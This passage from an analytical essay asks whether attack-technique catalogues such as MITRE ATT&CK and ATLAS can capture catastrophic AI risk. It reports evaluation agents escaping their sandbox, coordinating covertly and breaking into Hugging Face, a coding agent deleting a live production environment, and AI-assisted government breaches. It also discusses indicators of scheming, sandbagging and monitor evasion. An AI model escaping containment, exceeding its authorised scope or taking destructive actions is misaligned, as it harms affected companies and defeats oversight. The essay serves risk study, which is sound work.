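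A catalogue's authority is harder to protect when it includes speculative entries. When a manager asks why the company should pay to defend against an ATT&CK technique, the security team can usually point to an organisation that suffered from it. For a speculative entry, the team can offer only an argument, and the manager may reasonably wonder whether the contributor sells a product that addresses the threat. If the catalogue lists both kinds of entry together, doubts about the speculative ones can spread to the rest.

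ATLAS prints the grade of evidence on each entry, which helps, but people lose these labels when they copy the list into a spreadsheet or calculate a coverage score. It would be safer to publish unobserved methods as a separate layer and leave them out of the score by default. MITRE's editors could then move an entry out of that layer when a case turned up.

### Near misses

An attack that failed, or did less harm than it could have, may supply some of the missing evidence. CyOTE (2025), a research programme at Idaho National Laboratory, studied a Conficker worm infection at the German nuclear plant in Gundremmingen. Plant officials suspected that someone had accidentally brought the worm in on a USB drive. The plant's internal network had no internet connection, which stopped the worm from spreading to outside machines and kept attackers from reaching the infected ones. CyOTE's analysts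 still found 22 techniques in the incident and 78 observables, meaning traces that someone could have noticed.

In CyOTE's study of an intrusion at a water utility in Kansas, the attacker probably used the utility's own systems to shut down treatment processes, and he turned off a filter. A customer service specialist at the utility said customers' drinking water was unaffected. The study lists six techniques and 58 observables for this case.

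Conficker thus has almost four times as many techniques as the Kansas case, although the Kansas attacker interfered directly with water treatment and Conficker seems to have reached the nuclear plant by chance. A count of techniques can't show how close an incident came to disaster. To judge that, an analyst has to know which barrier prevented disaster and whether it would do so again. The barrier at Gundremmingen was the isolated network, which the operators had chosen. Srinivasan and Karimi report that when an attacker gained remote access to information about a New York dam's sluice gate in 2013, the gate happened to be offline for maintenance.

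Near misses also provide more trials than disasters do. Suppose a register held 20 comparable near misses, none of which became a disaster. By the formula used earlier, the chance of each one becoming a disaster could still be as high as about 14%. That is a weak limit, though far better than the one from six empty years. Unfortunately, near misses are also the easiest incidents for a company to keep quiet. An AI developer that caught a dangerous failure in time might never tell anyone outside.

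Accidents can help too. Alexander and colleagues suggest collecting examples of equipment failures and operating errors that didn't involve hackers, then asking how an attacker could cause the same result. If a valve once stuck and flooded a plant, engineers already know how bad the flood was, and need only work out which techniques could make the valve stick. These scenarios use techniques already in the matrix and are not grounds for adding new ones, but they supply evidence about physical consequences, which is what attack catalogues most often lack.

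### Laboratory demonstrations

A demonstration can show that a step works before any attacker has tried it. PLC-Blaster demonstrated a worm on Siemens controllers without needing a staffed chemical plant. Testers can similarly let an AI model attempt one step of a dangerous sequence in a closed environment.

They learn that the step is possible under those conditions, but not whether anyone would choose it or whether it would work against a defended target. Success at each step separately doesn't show that someone could carry out the whole sequence, because an early step may alert the defenders or leave the attacker without the access that a later step needs. Failure is also ambiguous, as the example of the 60 attempts shows.

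The approach suits some catastrophic risks much better than others. Real incidents already include many of the late steps of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, and testers can try the rest on spare equipment. For a model that escapes its developer's control, testers can check whether it copies itself out of a sandbox, but they can't learn from a sandbox how it would fare for months against people trying to shut it down. Nobody can test the release of a pathogen, so the last entries in that sequence would have to rest on argument and on evidence from accidents and natural outbreaks.

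## Does the format work when the AI system is the actor, or when nobody attacks?

MITRE begins every ATLAS tactic description with the words "The adversary is". In conventional security, the adversary is a person or group. A taxonomy of catastrophic risk also has to cover AI systems that exceed their authority and harms that nobody intended, so it matters how much the format depends on a human attacker.

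Asking who chose the harmful goal, if anyone did, separates four situations:

| Situation | Example | Where an analyst would look first |
|---|---|---|
| A person attacks an AI system | Twitter users corrupt Tay | ATLAS and OWASP's LLM list |
| A person attacks something else with an AI system's help | A hacker breaks into Mexican government agencies | ATT&CK |
| An AI system acts outside its authority | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OWASP's list for agents, and ATT&CK for the individual steps |
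| Harm arises with no attacker | A coding agent deletes a live system while fixing a bug | Hazard analysis from safety engineering |

Some incidents belong in more than one row. In the OpenClaw attacks, an outsider took over an agent and then used it against its owner. ATLAS also has a few cases in which nobody attacked a model. AI Era's *MITRE ATLAS* mentions one called SesameOp, in which a backdoor used OpenAI's Assistants API, an ordinary commercial service, as a command-and-control channel.

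### When a person attacks with an AI system's help

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker broke into at least nine Mexican public bodies, took over hundreds of internal systems and stole 195 million citizen records. These figures come from the security company Gambit, as reported in Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). ThaiCERT's earlier notice, *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), gave at least ten agencies, so the count isn't settled.

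The attacker combined manual work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. TechRadar reports Gambit's estimate that AI accounted for roughly 75% of the commands run remotely on the victims' machines. A person still chose the targets, so ATT&CK can describe the breach without a new kind of actor. MITRE added the breach to version 20 as a campaign, its term for a set of related intrusions.

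MITRE has also been adding techniques for this situation to ATT&CK. Hermes Codex, a security analysis site, lists two from version 19: Query Public AI Services, where attackers use public models for research and planning, and Generate Content, where they use AI to produce text, sound or images. In the release notes for version 20, MITRE announces further "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". The prompt injection entry in that release is presumably AI-focused, since its target is a model. ATT&CK therefore now also covers some attacks on AI systems, which MITRE once covered only in ATLAS.

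The techniques are mostly old. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, examined an intruder's use of Claude against a Mexican water utility and found that the methods came largely from public sources. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, Dragos was more concerned about speed, because the model cut the time to build and refine attack tools from days or weeks to hours.

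Technique labels don't record speed. Suppose two intruders use the same eight techniques against a company. One types every command over six weeks, and the other has a model write and run most of them in two days. The two intrusions would look identical in ATT&CK, although defenders would have far less time to catch the second intruder.

Anthropic found something similar when it mapped attackers' use of Claude to ATT&CK. The sample was 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). One espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100 but used about as many techniques as attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software around the model that let an agent carry out one stage of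 the attack after another. (The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught, so it may not represent attackers in general.)

A typical line in MITRE's record of the same campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, begins "the adversary used Claude Code" and then gives the purpose. This treats the agent as a tool, like PowerShell. That is reasonable while people direct the operation, but becomes less informative as the agent makes more of the decisions.

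### How OWASP separates components from actors

OWASP's LLM list mainly treats a model as a component of an application, which sends the model text and uses the reply. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, treats the AI system as an actor that makes plans, keeps a memory, uses tools and exchanges messages with other agents. A hidden instruction that would spoil one answer from a component could give an agent a new goal to pursue over many steps.

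The ten entries are:

1. Agent Goal Hijack
2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation
3. Identity and Privilege Abuse
4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected Code Execution
6. Memory and Context Poisoning
7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication
8. Cascading Failures
9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation
10. Rogue Agents

Most of these entries usually start with an outsider who deceives the agent or tampers with something it relies on. Cascading Failures can occur without an outsider, because one agent's accidental error can spread to others that trust its output.

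OWASP defines a rogue agent as one that departs from its intended function or authorised scope and acts harmfully or deceptively. An attacker may have caused the departure, but the entry concerns the agent's behaviour afterwards, whatever the cause. Each of the agent's actions may look legitimate in isolation.

The Rogue Agents entry gives misbehaving AI systems a place in a security vocabulary, but it is a single entry for everything such a system might do, much as "loss of control" is a single heading in the EU's Code. An engineer can't test a system for "rogue agent" the way they can test it for Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. Google DeepMind's taxonomy of rogue-AI behaviour, which The Stack reported, is an attempt to supply the missing detail.

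### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. Intruders attacked its systems from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

The agents were in an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* recounts that they escaped the test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure (the live systems behind its service).

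METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

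ATT&CK's format should work well for Hugging Face's defenders. OpenAI made the connection four days after the disclosure, but Hugging Face's staff could label what they saw without knowing who the intruder was. A stolen credential looks much the same in a log whether a person or a program uses it. The staff could look up each technique and choose defences without a theory of AI behaviour.

ATLAS also has an entry, Escape to Host, that seems to fit the agents' departure from their test environment. The one-click attack on OpenClaw involved the same technique, which PromptRiskDB lists as Demonstrated. The July incident might justify raising the technique to Realized, but that level requires a threat actor, and MITRE's staff would have to decide whether agents in a company's own evaluation count as one.

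The labels are less useful to OpenAI, which has to prevent its agents from doing this again. The labels leave out the motive, the coordination between agents and the evaluation setting.

ATT&CK's tactics record what an intruder wants at each stage, but not why the intruder is in the network. With human criminals, the motive seldom affects the repair, since a bank needs the same lock whatever the burglar's motive. When the intruder is an AI agent, however, its developer can change what produced the motive. If agents break into systems to learn how they will be scored, the developer might change the scoring or how it trains them. Protecting the answer key more carefully would not address the motive. METR's finding about motive is hedged, though, and a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what caused its actions, so a catalogue that recorded motives would need to grade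 the evidence for them separately.

Coordination is missing because a case study lists techniques in order, and the list can be the same for one agent and for 700. MITRE's staff could describe the message board in the prose around the list, but prose is harder to search and count than labels. OWASP's entry on inter-agent communication doesn't quite cover coordination either, because it is mostly about outsiders who forge or alter messages between agents. Here the messages got through and helped the agents act together.

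OpenAI had asked the agents to break into machines inside the test. Doing the same to Hugging Face was an intrusion, but an analyst would give both actions the same label. Security companies make this distinction for human testers with a written scope, which lists the systems the testers may attack. ATLAS has no field for scope, so a case study can show that an agent broke into a system, but can show that the agent lacked permission only with additional prose.

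Recorded Future treats the incident as a governance failure and warns defenders about autonomous systems that operate outside expected parameters. OpenAI had called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Recorded Future sells security intelligence and wrote the piece for a series on AI hype, so it had some reason to play down the novelty. But its explanation involves decisions made before any agent acted, and even a complete sequence of attack techniques would not include them.

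Four extra fields would fix much of this: the agent's assigned task, the limits of its authority, the number of agents and how they were linked, and when someone noticed. MITRE would not need to change its techniques. Investigators of human intrusions already record comparable facts about criminal groups and their victims.

MITRE does not appear to have recorded the case so far. Its July 2026 edition of the ATLAS file is dated as last modified on 27 May, more than six weeks before the attack. The introduction to the ATT&CK version 20 release notes highlights the Mexican breach and attacks on American water utilities but doesn't mention Hugging Face. A later edition of ATLAS may include the incident, though MITRE took only about a week to analyse the OpenClaw attacks.

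### Profiling an AI system as a threat actor

A few weeks before the Hugging Face incident, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) used a different cyber security tool, the Diamond Model, in *Signals in the Noise*. The model describes an intrusion by its adversary, capabilities, infrastructure and victim, and they treated an AI agent as the adversary. They believe this was the first formal use of such a profile for a non-human actor.

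Bollinger and colleagues describe two kinds of agent. A "power-seeking agent" escapes its original environment and acquires resources on its own. An agent in an "institutional compromise" has a legitimate job inside an organisation but pushes its task beyond the intended limits. In June 2026, they thought that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities a power-seeking agent would need, but that an institutional compromise required only existing abilities.

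The Hugging Face incident only partly fits either profile. The agents did escape, but their motive, as METR describes it, doesn't sound like a search for power, and they weren't doing an organisation's daily work either. A partial fit is to be expected if people design categories for an unfamiliar threat before they have many cases, as happened with MITRE's first tactics for industrial systems. The profile is still useful because an analyst has to describe the actor and its resources before listing any techniques.

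### Harm without an attacker: STAMP and STPA

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the production environment and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues, who describe the case, emphasise that the system was working as designed.

An analyst could label this Data Destruction, an ATT&CK technique, but that entry describes an adversary who destroys data to disrupt the victim, and its advice is mainly about stopping or surviving such an attack. OWASP's Excessive Agency fits better, since the agent evidently had more power than the job required. OWASP's Misinformation entry also covers failures without an attacker, though it is about false answers. Neither entry helps an engineer find the particular gap that let a bug fix turn into a deletion.

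Safety engineers have a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is based on the engineer Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which holds that accidents happen when controls fail to keep a system within certain limits. STPA is a procedure for finding such failures in advance. Unlike older methods, it doesn't assume that a part has broken, because several components can cause an accident together even when each does exactly what its designers intended.

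Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to AI systems. The standard procedure has four steps. Here they are for a simplified version of the cloud outage, with details invented where the published account is silent:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is that customers can't use the service. The hazard, a state of the system that can lead to the loss, is that the live environment is missing and nothing has replaced it.
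2. **Draw the control structure.** An engineer gives the agent a task and permissions. The agent sends commands to the production environment. Logs and health checks return information to the agent and the engineer.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command or approval in the diagram and asks when it would create a hazard.
4. **Work out how each could happen.** The analyst looks for causes, such as a missing approval step, a delayed warning or a wrong belief about the system.

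The third step replaces the search for attack techniques. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and all four apply to the outage:

| How the action is unsafe | Example from the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Someone fails to take it when it is needed | The engineer doesn't block the deletion |
| Someone takes it when it is dangerous | The agent deletes an environment that customers are using |
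| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the old environment before testing the new one |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Permissions granted for the bug fix remain active during the rebuild |

For the deletion, the fourth step might produce several explanations. The agent's picture of the environment may have lacked information about customers, the engineer may have seen only a message that the fix was in progress, or the permission system may not have distinguished between editing a file and removing everything. Each explanation leads to a different repair, but one rule covers them all: no agent may delete a live environment unless a tested replacement is running and a person has approved the change.

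None of these steps requires an attacker or a previous accident. An engineer could have done the whole analysis before anyone switched the agent on, which answers part of the objection about catastrophes that have never happened. The method also doesn't depend on whether the agent was malicious, and the same rule would stop a hijacked agent from deleting the environment.

STPA can also describe a slow loss of control. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts, found that people supervise agents less carefully as the agents prove useful. Reviewers read outputs less critically, lose track of what the agent has done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Nobody performs a technique at any point, but a control diagram can show the change as weakening feedback between the agent and its supervisor. An engineer can measure this, for example by planting errors and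 counting how many the reviewers catch.

The drawback is that every system needs its own diagram. Analysts can't simply reuse the results for a coding agent on an agent that manages a hospital's supplies, whereas the organisations running the two agents can look up the same ATT&CK entry on phishing. Barrett and colleagues reduce this problem with a reusable table of AI-specific prompts, arranged by the parts of a control system: the controller's decision procedure, its internal picture of the process, the process itself, and the actuators, sensors and delays. The table is perhaps the nearest thing to a technique list for failures without an attacker, though it lists causes rather than actions.

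Barrett and colleagues limit their analysis to a simple system in operation. They leave out several of the cases that worry people most, including groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves, and systems with no single controller, so their framework doesn't yet cover anything like the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident. They also set aside the problem of alignment, and say there can be no evidence yet on whether the method would work for AI far more capable than today's.

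### Behaviours as the units

Other researchers keep the AI system as the actor but classify its behaviour instead of its attack steps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It has seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control.
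- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, data or help beyond the permitted limits.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing an unintended goal that gave good results in training.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing alignment during use.

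An "indicator" is a behaviour that might signal loss of control, and an "indication" is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The maturity levels in ATLAS make a similar distinction for individual techniques, whereas the Institute's 0-to-5 warning scale grades the overall situation. At Level 1, indications come only from research or controlled evaluations. They include isolated incidents in real use at Level 2, consistent patterns across several deployments at Level 3, and widespread incidents at Level 4. At Level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures don't work.

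Coding the Hugging Face incident this way captures some of what technique labels omit. Breaking into another company's systems counts as unauthorised resource acquisition, and the message board looks like the coordination listed under manipulation. But the incident is hard to place on the scale. It began in an evaluation, as at Level 1, and ended in a real company's live systems, as at Level 2, and the scale doesn't seem to cover tests that leave the laboratory. Level 4 is the first level whose description mentions measurable harm, but it also mentions widespread incidents, and this was a single incident.

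One practical advantage of cataloguing behaviours rather than rare catastrophes is that cases already exist. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments and in real deployments. Bollinger and colleagues cite an observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that has documented hundreds of incidents from conversations people shared publicly. However, categories such as deception and scheming overlap, and they require a judgement about what lies behind an output. Analysts can therefore usually agree more easily that an agent left its sandbox than that it was scheming.

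Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, go further and test whether measured behaviours predict failures. They divide the risk into three factors:

- **Misaligned motive**, which includes self-preservation, power-seeking and excessive agreement with users.
- **Harm-enabling capability**, which covers autonomy, cyber skills and knowledge relevant to weapons.
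- **Monitoring evasion**, which includes recognising the situation, deceiving people and sabotaging controls.

They split these into 13 aspects, measured them with 29 tasks, and multiplied the three factor scores. They multiplied because they think loss of control needs all three factors at once, so a very capable model with no misaligned motive would score zero. But a single number can hide different problems. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 0.5 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion gets 0.12. Another that scores 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 also gets 0.12, although its developer would need to work on different things.

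To check the scores, Huang and colleagues ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases in closed environments. The cases involved agents that changed themselves beyond their permitted limits, undermined competing agents, pursued hidden goals or cooperated to get round restrictions. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the risky objective and a monitoring model didn't notice.

Across 13 models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate, so it accounts statistically for about 71% of the variation in failure rate between models. That is a strong result, but the sample is small. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so they aren't fully independent. When Huang and colleagues compared individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, which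 accounts for about a third of the variation. The score is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting where a given model will fail.

Part of the match may also come from the design, because the score includes the ability to evade monitoring and the definition of failure requires evading a monitor. At least one published example also has a system prompt with an instruction to keep a hidden copy of malicious code. An agent that complies is worrying, but it is following a bad instruction rather than forming a bad goal by itself. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that simulations are not real losses of control and that the field needs more realistic simulations.

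The scores for each factor are probably more useful to a developer than the total. The models averaged 0.71 for awareness of their situation, but only 0.21 for sabotage and 0.18 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test). So most detected monitoring much more readily than they acted against it. Training one Qwen model against its weakest motive scores cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%, with little loss of general ability. Adding a monitor given the forms of evasion to expect lowered the rate to 22%.

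Huang and colleagues could measure that improvement because they had a fixed list of aspects and ran the same cases before and after the change. Security teams use ATT&CK in much the same way to test their detections, so small, named, testable units also work when the AI system is the actor. They work less well for the cloud outage, because a coding agent with no interest in power or survival, no hidden goal and no reason to avoid its monitor could score close to zero and still delete the production environment.

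## Do lists of techniques say how likely or how severe a catastrophe is?

ATT&CK has one technique for encrypting a victim's files, and it covers both a dentist's laptop and the computers of every hospital in a region. Estimating risk from a list of techniques also requires information about how the steps depend on one another, how likely each is to succeed, what the target's defences do, and how much harm follows.

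### How Attack Flow adds order

Attack Flow is a diagram format from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense that shows how the steps of an attack depend on one another. Its main parts are:

- **Actions:** each is one use of a technique, such as sending a phishing email.
- **Conditions:** each describes the state of the world after an action, such as "the attacker has a working password". The diagram can continue one way if the condition is true and another way if it is false.
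- **Operators:** these join separate paths. AND means that every incoming path must succeed, and OR means that one is enough.

An arrow between two actions means that the second can't happen until the first has succeeded, so a defender learns more from it than the order of the actions.

In one of the Center's examples, an attacker tries to steal a password by spearphishing. If that fails, the attacker turns to password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. A plain list would include both techniques but wouldn't show that password spraying is the fallback.

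Suppose spearphishing works 30% of the time, and password spraying works 20% of the time when spearphishing has failed. The attacker gets in with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%. A perfect mail filter would lower this to 20%. A second login check that made any stolen or guessed password useless would lower it to zero, because both paths need a password. The analyst still has to find the probabilities elsewhere.

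Version 4 of *Attack Flow*, released in July 2026, supports ATLAS and the fraud framework F3 as well as ATT&CK, so one diagram can follow an attack from a poisoned web page to an agent and on to a bank account (Cunningham and Robbins, 2026). It can also draft a diagram from a written report and suggest techniques that often occur alongside those already in the diagram. Cunningham and Robbins tell teams to check the results against the source material. This check matters for risk estimates because a suggested step is a guess, and leaving it unmarked makes the attack look better documented than it is.

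### From single steps to a whole attack

If an attack has ten independent steps and each works 90% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the attacker has two independent methods for every step, each of which works 90% of the time, a step fails only when both methods fail. That happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises to 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. A catalogue with more techniques per tactic may therefore describe a much more dangerous situation, even if no single technique has become more reliable.

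Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a tenth of companies have a security product that blocks all ten steps, and the rest have nothing that blocks any of them. Each step then works at 90% of companies, and so does the whole attack. If each step instead fails at a different tenth of companies, the attack fails everywhere. So when each of the ten steps works at 90% of companies, the whole attack could work at anywhere from 0% to 90% of them.

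A second method also doesn't improve an attacker's chance of success if it fails whenever the first one does. For example, two ways of using the same stolen password both stop working once the victim changes it.

Retries can matter even more:

| Ten steps | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 90% each, independent, one try | 35% |
| 90% each, with two independent methods per step | 90% |
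| 90% each, all blocked at the same tenth of companies | 90% |
| 90% each, each blocked at a different tenth of companies | 0% |
| 50% each, independent, one try | 0.1% |
| 50% each, with up to five independent tries per step | 73% |

An attacker can keep trying only while nobody notices. Suppose each try at a step works half the time, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting someone who ends the attack. A try then succeeds with probability 50%, fails quietly with probability 45% and raises the alarm with probability 5%. After a quiet failure the attacker tries again, so the chance of eventually completing the step is 0.50 / 0.55, or 91%. The chance of completing an attack that needs ten such steps is 39%. If the defenders are more alert and each failure has a 50% chance of raising the alarm, an equally skilled attacker using the same techniques has a 67% chance of completing one step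 and a less than 2% chance of completing all ten.

### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how often models complete whole attacks. It builds simulated networks, called "ranges", that models can attack safely. One of them, The Last Ones, has four subnets and about 20 computers, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine milestones, which include scouting the network, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code).

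AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In May, a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

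If the steps are independent and equally difficult, a success rate of *p* per step gives a completion rate of *p*³²:

- *p*³² = 0.3 gives *p* ≈ 96.3%
- *p*³² = 0.6 gives *p* ≈ 98.4%

On these assumptions, the newer version finished twice as often because its failure rate per step fell from 3.7% to 1.6%. A modest gain in reliability per step can therefore greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack.

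However, the steps are probably not equally difficult. A model that always completed 31 steps and completed the other one 30% of the time would also finish 3 attempts in 10. By AISI's count, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over its ten attempts, so the seven that failed must have averaged about 18. If every step had a 96.3% success rate and one failure ended an attempt, the failed attempts should have averaged about 12. With only seven failed attempts, chance could explain the gap, but so could the hardest steps coming late.

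Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. If every step were equally difficult, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 21% of the time, and the chance of it never finishing in ten attempts would be about 9%. This again suggests, but does not prove, that a few difficult steps stopped the model.

Forecasts of completion rates depend on whether one step is much harder than the others. If all the steps are equally hard, the rates should rise fairly smoothly as models improve. But if one step is the obstacle, a model that learns to do it could go from rarely finishing to nearly always finishing.

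The 96.3% figure also depends on how the designers divided the attack into steps. Finishing three of ten attempts implies a success rate of 87.5% for each of the nine milestones, but would imply 98.8% per step if the designers had split the same attack into 100 steps. Per-step reliability therefore can't be applied to another attack unless its steps are of similar size.

Independence between steps is also doubtful, because a model that fails at a step can try something else. AISI did not penalize actions that would set off security alerts, so retrying only used up tokens. In separate tests, AISI found that success rates kept rising with the token budget, and that models solved about 8% of its tasks only late in long runs. The probability of completing a step therefore varies with how many tokens the attacker is willing to use.

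One way to avoid assuming that the steps are independent is to define each step's probability as the chance of completing it *given that the model has completed all the earlier ones*. The product of the 32 probabilities then equals the chance of finishing, however the steps are related, and 96.3% is their geometric mean. But evaluators who test each technique separately on a fresh machine don't measure these probabilities, because their tests leave out the effects of whatever the model learned or broke in earlier steps.

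*CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that testing tasks singly underestimates operational risk, but tests that hide these failures would be expected to make a model look more dangerous than it is. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 single tasks at least once and averaged a 59% success rate on whole scenarios. These figures aren't directly comparable, because solving a task at least once is easier than solving it on an average attempt.

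Ten attempts are too few to estimate a completion rate precisely. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true rate, which corresponds to 92% to 99% per step. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts, while later figures from Help Net Security show 3 of 10. A difference of one success is too small to change an estimate of the danger.

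### An attack with no planned steps

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, with endpoint protection (software that watches each computer for attacks) and a dedicated administrator machine. The models began with network access but no login credentials, and had to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password for the research section.

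Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, while the median was 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could still be as low as 78%, by the method used earlier for events that have never happened.

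The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even though The Decoder had reported by July that it had the best result on The Last Ones. Its high score on a planned sequence therefore didn't predict success when no sequence was planned.

Zero Energy has no fixed number of steps, so nobody can calculate a success rate per step for it. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had intended them to break into the externally exposed computers before reaching protected services, but they exploited a mistake in the range's router to skip that step. An analyst who had treated the break-in as necessary and unlikely to succeed would have badly underestimated their chances. A list of steps gives an upper limit on an attack's chance of success only if the attacker has no other route.

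The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to withstand every model released in 2026, and that it calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". More money, better software around the model or a human guide could improve them. But the conditions also favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of Windows' protections for stored credentials was off. The results could therefore overestimate what the models would do against a well-defended company.

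In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Help Net Security, he does think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also expects openly downloadable models to reach comparable ability during 2027. That would increase the number of possible attackers, which a range can't measure.

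The test also doesn't measure how severe an attack would be. Obtaining an administrator's password could lead to stolen research, a week without email or no harm, depending on what the attacker does next and how quickly the company recovers.

### Google DeepMind: measure the fall in the attacker's costs

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, approach risk through economics. They think the main danger is that AI will make the expensive parts of an attack cheap, so that people who couldn't previously afford such attacks will carry them out. Their method has four stages:

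1. **Choose typical attacks.** The researchers at Google DeepMind analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and chose seven representative kinds, including phishing, malware and denial of service.
2. **Find the bottlenecks.** They used records of real breaches and asked experts which stages cost an attacker the most time, effort and knowledge.
3. **Test the model on those stages.** Suitable measures include time taken, success rate, expertise required and how easily the attacker could repeat the task on other targets.
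4. **Combine the results.** The aim is a "cost differential score" for the model.

How much AI speeds up an attack depends on whether it speeds up the bottleneck. Suppose an attack takes a team 100 days: 70 to find an unknown software flaw, 20 to write a program that exploits it, and 10 for everything else. A model that makes "everything else" ten times faster cuts the total to 91 days, while one that makes finding the flaw ten times faster cuts it to 37. A tester who only counted the techniques each model improved might still score the first model higher, because "everything else" can include many techniques.

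The team tried Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges:

| Difficulty | Solved | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman (the simplest) | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 4 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 28 |
| Hard | 1 | 12 |
| All | 11 | 50 |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and didn't yet give them breakthrough abilities. The models in Zero Energy devised new techniques, which is a good reason to doubt that this conclusion still holds. Rodriguez and colleagues' other finding may have held up better. They found that evaluators concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence, where AI also showed considerable promise for attackers.

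AISI's median of $168 per successful run would be useful in scoring how likely an attack is, but someone would also need the cost of hiring people to do the same job and an estimate of how many more criminals would attack at the lower price. The researchers consider severity mainly when choosing which attacks to study, and they also favour attacks that are common in real incidents. Both choices make sense for a company deciding where to spend its security budget, but they could leave out a rare attack with enormous consequences.

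### SaferAI: estimate the harm itself

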